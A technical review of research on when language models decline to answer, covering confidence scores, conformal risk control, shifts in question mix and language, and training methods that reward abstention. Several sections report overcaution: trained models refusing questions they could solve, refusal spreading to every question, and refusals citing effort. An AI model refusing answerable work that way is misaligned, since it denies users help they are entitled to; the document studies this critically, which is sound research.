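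All four scores depend on the answering model in some way, even if it is never asked for its opinion. A score can also come from outside that model. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) breaks a scientific claim into conditions and uses a separate model to check whether sentences from the literature support or contradict each one. The confidence score is the largest gap between support and contradiction among the essential conditions. This method requires relevant evidence, which a system answering from memory doesn't have.

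### How well the scores separate right from wrong

Farquhar and colleagues compared several scores on five sets of questions and six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording, and 0.687 for a probe. The extra samples therefore clearly improved the results. But the models date from 2023, and P(True) improved with model size, so the gap may be smaller for newer models.

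Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested whether P(True) is worth a second prompt if the operator already has the token probabilities. He compared it with the average and the summed log-probability on multiple-choice questions, using five open models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. ARC-Challenge contains difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. These are the results for Qwen-7B, the model for which P(True) worked best:

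| Test | Score | AUROC | Error at 80% coverage | Error at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Average log-probability | 0.555 | 0.369 | 0.362 |
| ARC-Challenge | P(True) | 0.886 | 0.271 | 0.121 |
| ARC-Challenge | Summed log-probability | 0.753 | 0.235 | 0.148 |
| TruthfulQA | Average log-probability | 0.593 | 0.444 | 0.392 |
| TruthfulQA | P(True) | 0.667 | 0.395 | 0.351 |
| TruthfulQA | Summed log-probability | 0.742 | 0.375 | 0.257 |

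On ARC-Challenge, P(True) reduced the error at 80% coverage from 0.369 to 0.271. Answering every question gave an error of 0.398, so about 18 of every 20 answers that P(True) withheld were wrong. The summed log-probability had a lower error than P(True) at this coverage and did not require a second prompt.

The summed score's advantage over P(True) doesn't show that it is better at spotting errors, because the log-probability also selects the answer. P(True) was applied to the options with the highest average log-probability, while the summed score was applied to those with the highest sum. Even a perfect ranking of the answers that P(True) scored could only lower the error at 80% coverage to (0.398 − 0.2)/0.8, or about 0.248. The summed score reached 0.235, so more of the highest-sum answers must have been correct. On ARC-Challenge, the summed score's AUROC is lower than P(True)'s. The main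 comparison omits the natural combination of applying P(True) to the highest-sum answers.

The case for P(True) is weaker on TruthfulQA. For Qwen-7B, the summed score had the higher AUROC and the lower error at both levels of coverage. For TinyLlama, the smallest model, P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.363, so it usually ranked wrong answers above correct ones. A small change in the verification prompt raised the AUROC of Qwen-1.5B from 0.548 to 0.620. Phalod suggests that a model may detect a fragile chain of reasoning more easily than a fluent falsehood, but the two tests differ in too many ways to establish this.

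Some of the benefit of a probe comes from better calibration. Subramani and colleagues scored confidence estimators by the value of the resulting decisions, with 1 meaning that every correct output was trusted and every wrong one rejected. Across six models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the raw probability of the answer scored 0.72, the recalibrated probability 0.79, and a probe on a late layer 0.83. On calls to software tools, the three scores were 0.53, 0.78 and 0.87. On summaries of scientific papers, they were 0.66, 0.77 and 0.77, so the probe did no better than recalibration.

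Davidov and colleagues found larger gains on competition mathematics. Qwen2.5 solved 43% of the problems in OlympiadBench. When the system abandoned 90% of its attempts, 91% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 75% for the best alternative method. Phi-3 solved only 16% of the problems, but at the same rate of abandonment 64% of its remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the best alternative. A poor probe, however, can leave a system able to answer very few questions. In tests by Salem and colleagues with a 10% limit on errors, the system could answer 84.9% of ARC-Challenge questions using the probability of the chosen option, but only 5.0% using a linear probe.

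### Choosing a cut-off with a guarantee

A cut-off that worked on held-out questions may have worked by luck. Conformal risk control corrects for this. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, describes the standard version, which assigns each held-out question a loss between 0 and 1. For example, the loss can be 1 if the system releases a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. With n questions and a limit of α, the method chooses the most permissive cut-off for which

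(total loss + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 accounts for the worst case, in which the system releases a wrong answer to the next question. With 999 held-out questions and a limit of 5%, the system may release at most 49 wrong answers to them. The chance that it releases a wrong answer to the next question is then at most 5%.

This proof requires that a stricter cut-off never increases the loss. The number of released errors meets this condition, but risk does not. In the invented list of ten drafts from the first section, reducing coverage from 60% to 40% raised risk from 17% to 25%, because the stricter cut-off removed two correct answers and kept the confident error.

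Angelopoulos handles risk with a different loss. A released wrong answer costs 1, a released correct answer costs 0, and an abstention costs α. The average loss is at most α exactly when the risk is at most α. Since a stricter cut-off can raise this loss, the guarantee becomes weaker. The average loss can exceed α by up to

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K]/(n + 1),

where K is the largest number of places that the cut-off moves in the ranked list when one question is removed, and E[K] is its average. With 999 questions, a limit of 10% and an average K of 5, the excess is at most 0.009. If the system answers 60% of questions, this corresponds to a risk of at most about 11.5%. Angelopoulos expects K to be small when the score ranks answers reasonably well, so a good score also gives a tighter guarantee.

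*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that these guarantees hold on average over both the choice of held-out questions and the new question. They don't limit each answer's chance of being wrong to 5%. Confident answers may almost always be correct, while those just above the cut-off are wrong much more often. A user can't tell from the guarantee which kind of answer they are seeing.

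Salem and colleagues aim for a stronger statement, that with 95% confidence the true risk at the chosen cut-off is at most 10%. This requires at least 29 released answers on the held-out questions, even if all of them are correct, because a system with a true risk of 10% would get 28 in a row right more than 5% of the time.

In tests on ARC-Challenge, a single cut-off exceeded the 10% limit in 9% to 11% of trials instead of the intended 5%, even though the held-out and test questions came from the same pool. The paper attributes this to the small number of held-out questions, about 586. Another likely reason is that the method checks 100 possible cut-offs and keeps the most permissive one that passes, so a cut-off is more likely to pass by chance than if only one were checked. The test halves were also small, so some of the violations may be measurement noise.

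### When the questions change

All of these guarantees assume that the new question is exchangeable with the held-out ones. Roughly, this means that if someone shuffled the new question in with the held-out ones, no one could tell which one was new. The assumption fails if users start to ask harder questions, the topic changes, or the developer edits the prompt.

A change in the mix of questions can raise the overall risk even if the model and the threshold stay the same. Suppose a threshold gives a risk of 2% on easy questions and 18% on hard ones. If the system answers equal numbers of both, the overall risk is 10%. If three quarters of the answers are to hard questions, it rises to 14%. Even before the change, people who mostly asked hard questions faced a much higher risk than the 10% average.

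Salem and colleagues tested this by choosing a cut-off on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then increasing the share of hard ones to half. The violation rate was 47% for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B. They had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence score, which could have exaggerated the effect, so they repeated the test using another model's score. The limit was still violated in 31% to 39% of trials.

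Setting a separate cut-off for each level of difficulty reduced the original violation rate to zero for Qwen and Llama and to 11% for Gemma. Salem and colleagues then developed a version that aims to keep the risk within the limit for all groups at once. It uses stricter bounds to allow for the number of groups, and tries the cut-off for the most specific group first. When the mix of questions stayed the same, this version had no violations for Qwen in 500 trials, but coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8%. Gemma's coverage fell from 29.4% to 8.4%. The method can protect only groups that the developer defines in advance.

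Changing the prompt can raise the risk as much as changing the questions. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step but kept the old cut-off, the risk rose to 20.3%, twice the limit. A new cut-off reduced it to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Wording the prompt more formally made almost no difference, which suggests developers can't easily guess which edits will matter.

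Sometimes an old cut-off makes the system too cautious instead. With a cut-off chosen on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, Llama answered only 28.8% of ARC-Challenge questions. Resetting the cut-off with 500 graded ARC-Challenge questions raised this to 70.4%. Grading errors have a similar effect. Flipping 10% of the correctness labels in the held-out data cut Qwen's coverage from 84.9% to 8.5%, because many correct answers then counted as confident errors.

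Newly graded questions can correct a cut-off, but they may not be enough to correct the confidence score itself. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. After training only on trivia, it still ranked arithmetic questions well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its probabilities were poor. Its Brier score on arithmetic was 0.194, compared with 0.042 after training on arithmetic and other tasks. Recalibration could fix much of that. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the AUROC was only 0.606, compared with 0.853 after the broader training, a difference that recalibration cannot recover. Farquhar and colleagues also found that their probe became less accurate on types of questions it had not been trained on.

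### Unequal service across languages

A change of language can also weaken the ranking. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested models in English and 16 African languages. The main test, AfriMMLU, contains professional translations of 500 English multiple-choice questions. For seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the probability of the chosen option had an average AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages.

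Grimbly set each model's risk limit to its error rate when it answers every English question. Within that limit, the models could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions on average, partly because they were only half as accurate in these languages as in English. But a perfect ranking of the same answers, with every correct answer above every wrong one, would have allowed 50.8% coverage, so the weak ranking accounts for about half of the shortfall. Even 7.6% is optimistic, because Grimbly chose the cut-offs on the same questions he used to measure coverage.

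Recalibrating the models separately for each language reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.43 to about 0.05. Coverage stayed at about 7.5% because recalibration kept the answers in the same order of confidence, so checking calibration alone would not reveal the remaining problem.

It is less clear whether the models are worse at judging themselves in African languages or find the questions harder. Confidence also ranked answers poorly on the most difficult English questions. When Grimbly kept only enough of these questions to match the accuracy in African languages, the gap in AUROC almost disappeared. When he instead compared questions that were equally difficult in English, between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, but the models still answered the African versions less accurately. Neither comparison separates the two possibilities. Under either explanation, a system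 held to the English error rate would almost never answer questions in these languages.

Larger models didn't close the gap. Between the 1.5-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.82 in English but only from 0.30 to 0.39 in the African languages. Machine translation into English raised accuracy by 0.09 and AUROC by 0.06 in eight smaller models. These are all open models answering multiple-choice questions, so the gap may differ for the strongest current systems or for free-form answers.

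### Consistent, confident errors

An external threshold can only withhold an error if the error has a low score. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats every time. They generated 15 additional answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all of them had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. They then measured how well each score separated these errors, and the less consistent ones, from correct answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, the AUROCs were:

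| Score | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| The same probe plus a probe on a second model | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition. When all samples agree, the entropy is zero, which is the best possible score, so a correct answer can at most tie with a self-consistent error. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and designed their method for arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) makes the same point about consistency checks in general. The drop for the other scores is more informative, because their definitions don't require a repeated error to have a high P(True) or to resemble a correct answer in the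 model's activations.

Tan and colleagues also compared nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If this trend continues in stronger models, these scores will miss a growing share of the remaining errors. The researchers suggested misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training as possible causes, but did not test either.

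A stricter cut-off on semantic entropy can't remove errors that the model repeats in every sample. Suppose 5% of the answers on which all samples agree are wrong. Even the strictest cut-off releases all the answers in this group, so a developer who wants a risk of at most 3% has no suitable cut-off. Conformal risk control would detect the excess risk on the held-out questions, but could only reduce it by withholding every answer.

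A second model can help because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore passed each answer through a second model and combined a probe on the second model's activations with the original probe. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, adding Llama-3.1-70B raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors in SciQ from 0.825 to 0.879, while a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised it only to 0.845. The largest gain came from a model ten times the size of the one it checked, and an operator able to run that model on every question could also use it to write the answers.

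## Training experiments that teach a model to decline

Training can change a model's answers as well as its refusals, so the results are harder to interpret than those of an external threshold. If a model makes fewer errors after training, it may have learned to answer more questions correctly, to decline more questions of every kind, or to decline the questions it would have got wrong, and only the last of these is an improvement in abstention.

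Researchers mostly use supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to teach models to decline. In supervised fine-tuning, they write the response they want for each training question, and the model learns to reproduce it.

### Turning wrong answers into "I don't know"

To put "I don't know" into the training data, a developer first has to find out what the model doesn't know. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked the model every training question once and compared its answer with the correct one. In their main version, the training text keeps the correct answer and adds "I am sure" if the model got the question right and "I am unsure" if it didn't. In a second version, a phrase such as "It is not known" replaces the answer to every question the model got wrong. The LLaMA models they trained are old, but the method is still used. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models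 Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) chose it because it was widely adopted.

After training with the second version, LLaMA-13B answered 44% of the test questions in ParaRel, a set of questions about simple facts such as a person's citizenship, and got 87.1% of those right. Zhang and colleagues also ran the original model on the same questions to help separate better abstention from better answering. The original model was right on 78.5% of the questions that the trained model answered but only 41.5% of the whole test, so it must have been right on only about 12% of the questions that the trained model refused. The refusals were therefore well chosen, and the rise from 78.5% to 87.1% came from better answers.

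Models that had very low accuracy before being trained to decline did not learn to pick the questions they were more likely to get right. On MMLU, the smallest model answered 5.8% of the questions after this training. Before it, the same model was no more accurate on those questions (18.4%) than on the whole test (21.2%).

A drawback in the same experiment was that R-Tuning made LLaMA-13B refuse many questions that it got right after ordinary fine-tuning. When Zhang and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on the correct answer to every training question, it got 66.5% of the ParaRel test right. Even if this version was right on every question that the R-Tuning version answered, it must also have been right on at least 40% of the questions that the R-Tuning version refused.

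In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) suggest that this happens because the quiz records what the model could answer before training, but training changes what it can answer. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on questions it already answered correctly and confidently, so that the training added little new knowledge. Among the MMLU questions on which the model had originally given the correct option a probability below 0.5, that probability rose for 69%. It may not have risen enough to change every answer, but the old labels would still train the model to say "I don't know" to all of these questions.

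A second problem is that two very similar questions can receive opposite labels because the model happened to get one right and the other wrong. Zhu and colleagues report that labeling by correctness alone reduced accuracy on TriviaQA from 45.1% to 28.6%. To address this, they first run a short rehearsal like the one on MMLU and discard the failed questions on which the model improves. From the remaining failures, they use those with the least certain answers as "I don't know" examples. This should reduce unnecessary refusals, but it leaves out confident errors, which external thresholds miss too.

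Zhang and colleagues also tested models on unanswerable questions, such as one about the lifespan of an invented animal, the Leogoteo. Models trained with the second version refused at least 97% of them. But these tests contained no answerable questions, so a model that refused every unfamiliar question would have done just as well.

### The threshold hidden in a reward

Reinforcement learning avoids out-of-date labels because it grades the responses that the model gives at each stage of training. Suppose a correct answer earns +1, an abstention r and a wrong answer −1. An answer with probability p of being correct earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so answering pays when 2p − 1 > r. The threshold is

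t = (1 + r)/2.

Setting r to −0.5, 0 or 0.5 therefore gives a threshold of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The corresponding error penalty, L = (1 + r)/(1 − r), is 1/3, 1 or 3.

This threshold also appears in the individual updates. If five of eight responses to a question are wrong, one is correct and two are abstentions, the average reward with r = 0 is −0.5, so the abstentions are above average and become more likely. If instead five are correct and one is wrong, the average is +0.5 and abstaining becomes less likely. In general, an abstention earns more than the group's average reward exactly when the share of attempted answers that are correct is below (1 + r)/2.

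In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with r = 0. They took the training questions from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and used another language model as the grader. They also trained a control model that received −1 for both abstentions and errors, which corresponds to r = −1 and a threshold of zero. The table gives the results for Llama on CRAG when it could consult retrieved documents. The risks are calculated from the other columns.

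| Training | Implied t | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| R-Tuning | – | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 41% |
| Reinforcement, r = −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| Reinforcement, r = −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 32% |
| Reinforcement, r = 0 (TruthRL) | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |
| Reinforcement, r = 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 24% |

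Wei and colleagues score a model by subtracting its share of wrong answers from its share of correct ones. TruthRL raised this score from 5.3 to 37.2. The control model, which almost never abstained, reached 20.8, so about half of the gain came from better answers.

The other half came from abstention, and the model's abstentions were better targeted than random ones. Per 100 questions, TruthRL produced 23.8 more abstentions than the control, 20.1 fewer errors and 3.7 fewer correct answers. Withholding the same number of the control's answers at random would have removed about 9 errors and 14 correct answers. This comparison can't show whether an external threshold on the control model would have worked equally well. That requires a test at matched coverage, which other researchers have since run.

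The control's error rate also doesn't show how differently the two models handle hard questions. On a subset that almost no method could answer, TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time and was otherwise wrong, while the control was wrong nearly every time.

Wei and colleagues conclude that r = 0 is the best reward for abstaining. But their score subtracts one point per error and gives nothing for an abstention, the same rule they used to train the r = 0 model. If the score gives half a point for each abstention, the model trained with r = 0.5 wins by 51.6 to 49.2, so the best value of r depends on how much errors harm the user.

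The four rewards also allow a rough check of the formula. When the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the answers that disappear should be those with a 50% to 75% chance of being correct. Correct answers fell by 6.1 points and wrong ones by 3.6, so about 63% of the lost answers were correct, which fits the formula. The step from 0 to 0.25 also fits, since 17% of the lost answers were correct. The step from 0.25 to 0.5 doesn't fit, because only 13% were correct and the formula predicts at least 25%. These are net differences between separately trained models, so they can't show how a model treated individual questions.

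Adding the quiz from R-Tuning to TruthRL lowered its score on CRAG from 37.2 to 32.7. In this variant, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question before training. If none was correct, they rewarded "I don't know" with +1 and penalized everything else. They attribute the drop to the fixed labels. Replacing the language model grader with simple text matching did far more damage, producing a model that declined almost every question.

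### One model for each penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the penalty for errors instead of the reward for abstaining. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives the model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for an error, as in the derivation of Chow's rule. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B for each penalty on puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver has to work out who is which from the statements of five to seven people.

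Without a penalty, the model solved about 84% of the puzzles and gave wrong answers to most of the others. With L = 1, it solved 77.5%, declined 19.5%, and got 3% wrong. With L = 10, more than 99% of its answers were correct. With L = 20, it declined every puzzle.

High accuracy among the released answers doesn't show that the model declined the right problems. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore gave the declined problems to the model trained without a penalty. They did this with Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems:

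| L | Threshold t | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy of the L = 0 model on the declined problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | – |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 41.4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 54.8% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 75.2% |

The L = 0 model solved 33.6% of the problems that the L = 1 model declined. It would have solved about 88.5% of them if the L = 1 model had declined problems at random. This is good evidence that the L = 1 model abstains better, not just more often. The last column rises with the penalty, as it should, and stays below the threshold in every row. But high penalties also lose correct answers, since the L = 10 model declined many problems that the L = 0 model could solve.

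Selection was weaker on medical knowledge. On MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, the L = 0 model got 50.1% right overall and 37.6% right on the questions that the L = 1 model declined. The L = 5 model answered only 7% of the questions and got 87.0% of those right.

An operator who wants several levels of caution would need several models. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to avoid this on MATH by training one model with varying penalties and stating the penalty in the prompt. Its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 across the separate models.

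The separate models can also form a cascade. The most cautious model receives the question first, and each "I don't know" passes it to the next model until one answers. A cascade from L = 10 down to L = 0 reached 88.1% accuracy on the puzzles with an average of 2.2 model calls, and 90.0% on MATH with 1.6. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the L = 0 model gave 91.1%, so the cascade's main advantage was that it needed less computation.

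A cascade that ends with the L = 0 model almost never abstains, so it makes many of the errors that abstaining would have avoided. On MATH, stopping at L = 1 gave 88.5% correct, 6.9% wrong and 4.6% abstained. Passing the remaining questions to the L = 0 model added 1.4 points of correct answers and 3.1 points of errors. The cascade that stopped at L = 1 matched the accuracy of the L = 0 model alone, with about 40% fewer errors.

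Allowing the L = 1 model up to 64 attempts at each puzzle also raised its accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%. Its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, while its errors rose from 3% to 7%. Many of its first refusals therefore came from a failed line of reasoning on a puzzle it could solve.

### When the model never tries abstaining

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, repeated the experiment with different rewards for abstaining and two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B. These are their results on MedMCQA, as percentages of correct, wrong and declined questions:

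| r | Implied t | Granite: correct / wrong / declined | Qwen: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

A higher reward for abstaining always made the model abstain more, but did not always make it better at choosing which questions to decline. With r = 0, Qwen declined more questions than before training and made as many errors, while its correct answers fell by almost ten points. Only r = 0.3 clearly improved its selection, reducing the risk from 29% to 18%. The test set had only about 100 questions, so a share near 50% is uncertain by about ten points in either direction, and many of the smaller differences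 may be noise.

On MATH, Granite abstained too rarely before training for the reward to reinforce abstention. Only 0.03% of its responses were "I don't know", which is about one abstention in every 400 groups of eight responses to the same question. After training with r = −0.25, it solved 66% of the problems, up from 46%, and never abstained.

Jha and colleagues tried to solve this with supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. One version replaced a random 30% of the answers in the training data with "I don't know". The other followed R-Tuning and replaced the answers to questions the model had got wrong. With the random version and r = −0.5, the model declined 39% of the MATH problems and got 26% wrong, about half the original error rate.

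The prepared model solved only 35% of the problems, and 43% of the answers it gave were wrong. The model trained with reinforcement learning alone never abstained, yet only 34% of its answers were wrong.

The R-Tuning labels did worse. They left the model saying "I don't know" to about 60% of the questions before reinforcement learning began, and its performance never recovered. With r = −0.5, it solved 21.3% of the MATH problems, declined 44.4% and had a risk of about 61%, which was higher than before training. On MedMCQA, random preparation mostly added refusals. With r = −0.25, Granite declined 21% of the questions with the preparation and 7% without it, but about half of its answers were wrong in both cases. The supervised step can produce abstentions for the reward to reinforce, but in these tests it did not teach the model when to abstain.

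### Using failed attempts to teach refusal

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) modifies TruthRL to make the training signal for abstaining depend more strongly on the difficulty of the question. In each group of eight responses, it calculates q, the share of attempts that are correct, and adds 1 − 2q to the signal for abstentions. This term ranges from +1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. It is zero at q = 0.5, so TIAR keeps TruthRL's threshold and strengthens the signal on either side of it.

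Pan and colleagues make this adjustment after comparing each reward with the group's average. Changing the reward itself would raise the average on hard questions and weaken the signal for rare correct answers. When they tried that simpler version, accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B were trained on 656 CRAG questions, all with known answers. They were tested on AbstentionBench, which includes questions that can't be answered as asked, for example because they omit necessary information or rest on a false premise. Its main measure, F1, combines the share of such questions that the model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified, so a model can't get a high score just by refusing everything.

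The evidence that TIAR improves on TruthRL is weak. Pan and colleagues say it achieves the best F1 in five of six categories, but in their main table, which has one data set per category, the Llama version has the outright best score in only one. Across the whole benchmark, TIAR beat TruthRL on 17 of 31 data sets. If each method were equally likely to win on any data set, TIAR would win at least 17 more than a third of the time. Pan and colleagues also trained each model only once. On the questions with unknown answers, TIAR's F1 was 97.9 and TruthRL's was 95.8, but these percentages are consistent with a test that had 23 unanswerable questions and in which TIAR made one unnecessary refusal and TruthRL made two.

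Some of the other gains came from declining more often. On subjective questions, the Llama version of TIAR declined 69.7% of those it should have, up from 66.5%, but the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 85.5% to 83.9%. Accuracy on answerable questions was almost unchanged on average, so better answering doesn't explain the result. The main comparison omits the untrained models, so it can't show how much of the ability to recognize unanswerable questions came from training.

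### Judging the question or judging oneself

A model rewarded for well-chosen abstentions could learn to estimate its own chance of success on each question, or it could learn which kinds of question it usually gets wrong. The second strategy is easy on the knights and knaves puzzles, because the hard ones contain nested conditions and phrases such as "if and only if". The L = 1 model declined about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. A simple rule based on the wording could produce much the same pattern, but so could real self-assessment, since the model also tends to get the hard puzzles wrong.

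The strategy a model has learned matters when the questions change, though a user may not care about it on a fixed set of questions. Wei and colleagues took models trained on CRAG's factual questions and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original Llama model solved 83.0% of the problems. After R-Tuning, it declined 91.3% and solved 2.4%, so it had clearly not learned to judge whether it could solve a problem. The model trained with TruthRL solved 84.6% and declined 2.7%. It had therefore not learned to refuse anything unfamiliar, but it declined too few problems to show much about whether it can pick out the ones it would get wrong.

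Mohamadi and colleagues examined the models' reasoning in 44 refusals on the puzzles and found that 59% cited time or effort, as in "This is taking too long". Only 14% came after the reasoning had reached a contradiction or a similar dead end. On one puzzle that the L = 0 model always solved, the L = 10 model declined 72% of the time, and in one attempt it followed the same reasoning as the L = 0 model but stopped just before the solution. Long or complicated reasoning may therefore trigger a refusal even when the model is close to a correct answer. However, the reasons a model gives may not be what caused the refusal.

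A stricter test would keep the question the same and change what the model knows. For example, researchers could teach one copy of a model the year of Rømer's death and leave another copy without that fact. If the model judges its own knowledge, only the copy that lacks the fact should decline. If it has learned to refuse questions about the death dates of obscure astronomers, both copies will decline.

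## Why trained refusal can spread to every question, and training a confidence report instead

A model that learns to refuse hard questions may start refusing easy ones too, and in the worst case it refuses everything. Che and colleagues prove that this can happen even under a scoring rule that would lead a rational test-taker to answer exactly the questions they should. Unlike the test-taker, a model in training takes many small steps, each in the direction that currently raises its reward, rather than calculating the best strategy.

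### Two forces with a common factor

Che and colleagues treat the decision to answer as a gate. For each question, the model calculates a number v and answers with probability

s(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

This is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model answers 88% of the time at v = 2, half the time at v = 0 and about 0.1% of the time at v = −7.

With a penalty of L for an error, an answer with probability p of being correct earns m = p(1 + L) − L on average, and Chow's rule is to answer when m is positive. The expected reward is s(v) × m. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the model at the start of training. If β is the weight of this penalty and v₀ is the starting value of v, each training step moves v in proportion to

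s′(v) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

The first term in the brackets comes from the reward and the second from the KL penalty, which pulls v back toward v₀. The slope of the logistic function, s′(v) = s(v)(1 − s(v)), multiplies both. It is about 0.11 when the model answers 88% of the time and 0.001 when it answers 0.1% of the time. The distance from v₀ keeps growing as v falls, but s′(v) shrinks exponentially, so the pull toward v₀ fades as the model gets close to refusing every question.

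The KL penalty also does little to discourage refusing every question. For a model that starts by answering 88% of the time, the divergence at total refusal is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With β = 0.01, the penalty is about 0.02 points per question. If developers measured the divergence in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the trained one, it would grow without limit as the answer rate approached zero. That would keep the model answering at least occasionally, but it isn't standard practice.

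### Three conditions for collapse

A slow gate can still reach the right decision. If every question had its own v, training would settle at v₀ + m/β, and for a small β the model would follow Chow's rule on almost every question. According to Che and colleagues, refusal spreads only under three conditions:

1. Answering every question loses points on average, which means that the average p is below the threshold t.
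2. All questions share one bounded readout. The model calculates v as a constant plus a coefficient times a confidence signal between 0 and 1, and it uses the same constant and coefficient for every question.
3. Abstention is an action that the model can choose during training.

In a hypothetical training set, 80% of the questions are hard, with p = 0.25, and 20% are easy, with p = 0.95. At L = 4.5, the threshold is about 0.82. Answering a hard question loses 3.125 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.725, so answering everything loses an average of 2.355 points per question. Training reduces this loss by lowering the shared constant, which makes the model answer fewer easy questions as well as fewer hard ones. Training could keep the model answering easy questions by giving the confidence signal a larger coefficient. But the signal never exceeds 1, so the coefficient would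 have to be large, and it grows very slowly once the model almost never answers.

The average reward does little to reveal this problem. In this example, it rises from −2.355 to 0 as the model comes to refuse every question. The best possible strategy, answering only the easy questions, would earn 0.145, so a model that refuses everything has made 94% of the possible improvement in average reward.

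The reward curve also looks like steady progress. When answers are rare, s′(v) is almost equal to s(v), so on a question with negative m the answer rate falls at about s² × |m|. After training time T, the answer rate is therefore about 1/(|m| × T), and the expected reward is about −1/T. Che and colleagues prove a similar result for questions that share a readout, up to logarithmic factors and for a limited period. Training for ten times as long removes roughly nine tenths of the remaining loss, so developers would notice the problem only if they also tracked how often the model answers questions it can solve.

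The model can eventually recover, because the coefficient on the confidence signal keeps growing. But recovery time increases exponentially with the size of the coefficient required.

### How group normalization changes the penalty

A common training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) subtracts the average reward for a group of responses from each response's reward, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. When the model rarely answers, this division cancels the penalty that the developer chose.

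In a group of eight responses with seven refusals and one wrong answer, the wrong answer scores −4.5. The average is −0.56 and the standard deviation is 1.49, so the wrong answer's normalized reward is −2.65. If the one answer is correct instead, it scores 1, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so its normalized reward is +2.65. After normalization, errors and correct answers count equally, as they would with L = 1, so the threshold is 0.5 instead of 0.82. At L = 4.5, the model should refuse a question it would get right 70% of the time, but training pushes it to answer.

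This happens only while a group rarely contains more than one answer. When answers are more common, the intended threshold applies again. On questions with p between 0.5 and 0.82, the two effects balance at an answer rate of roughly one over the group size. The group size then determines how often the model answers these questions, and a harsher penalty makes little difference.

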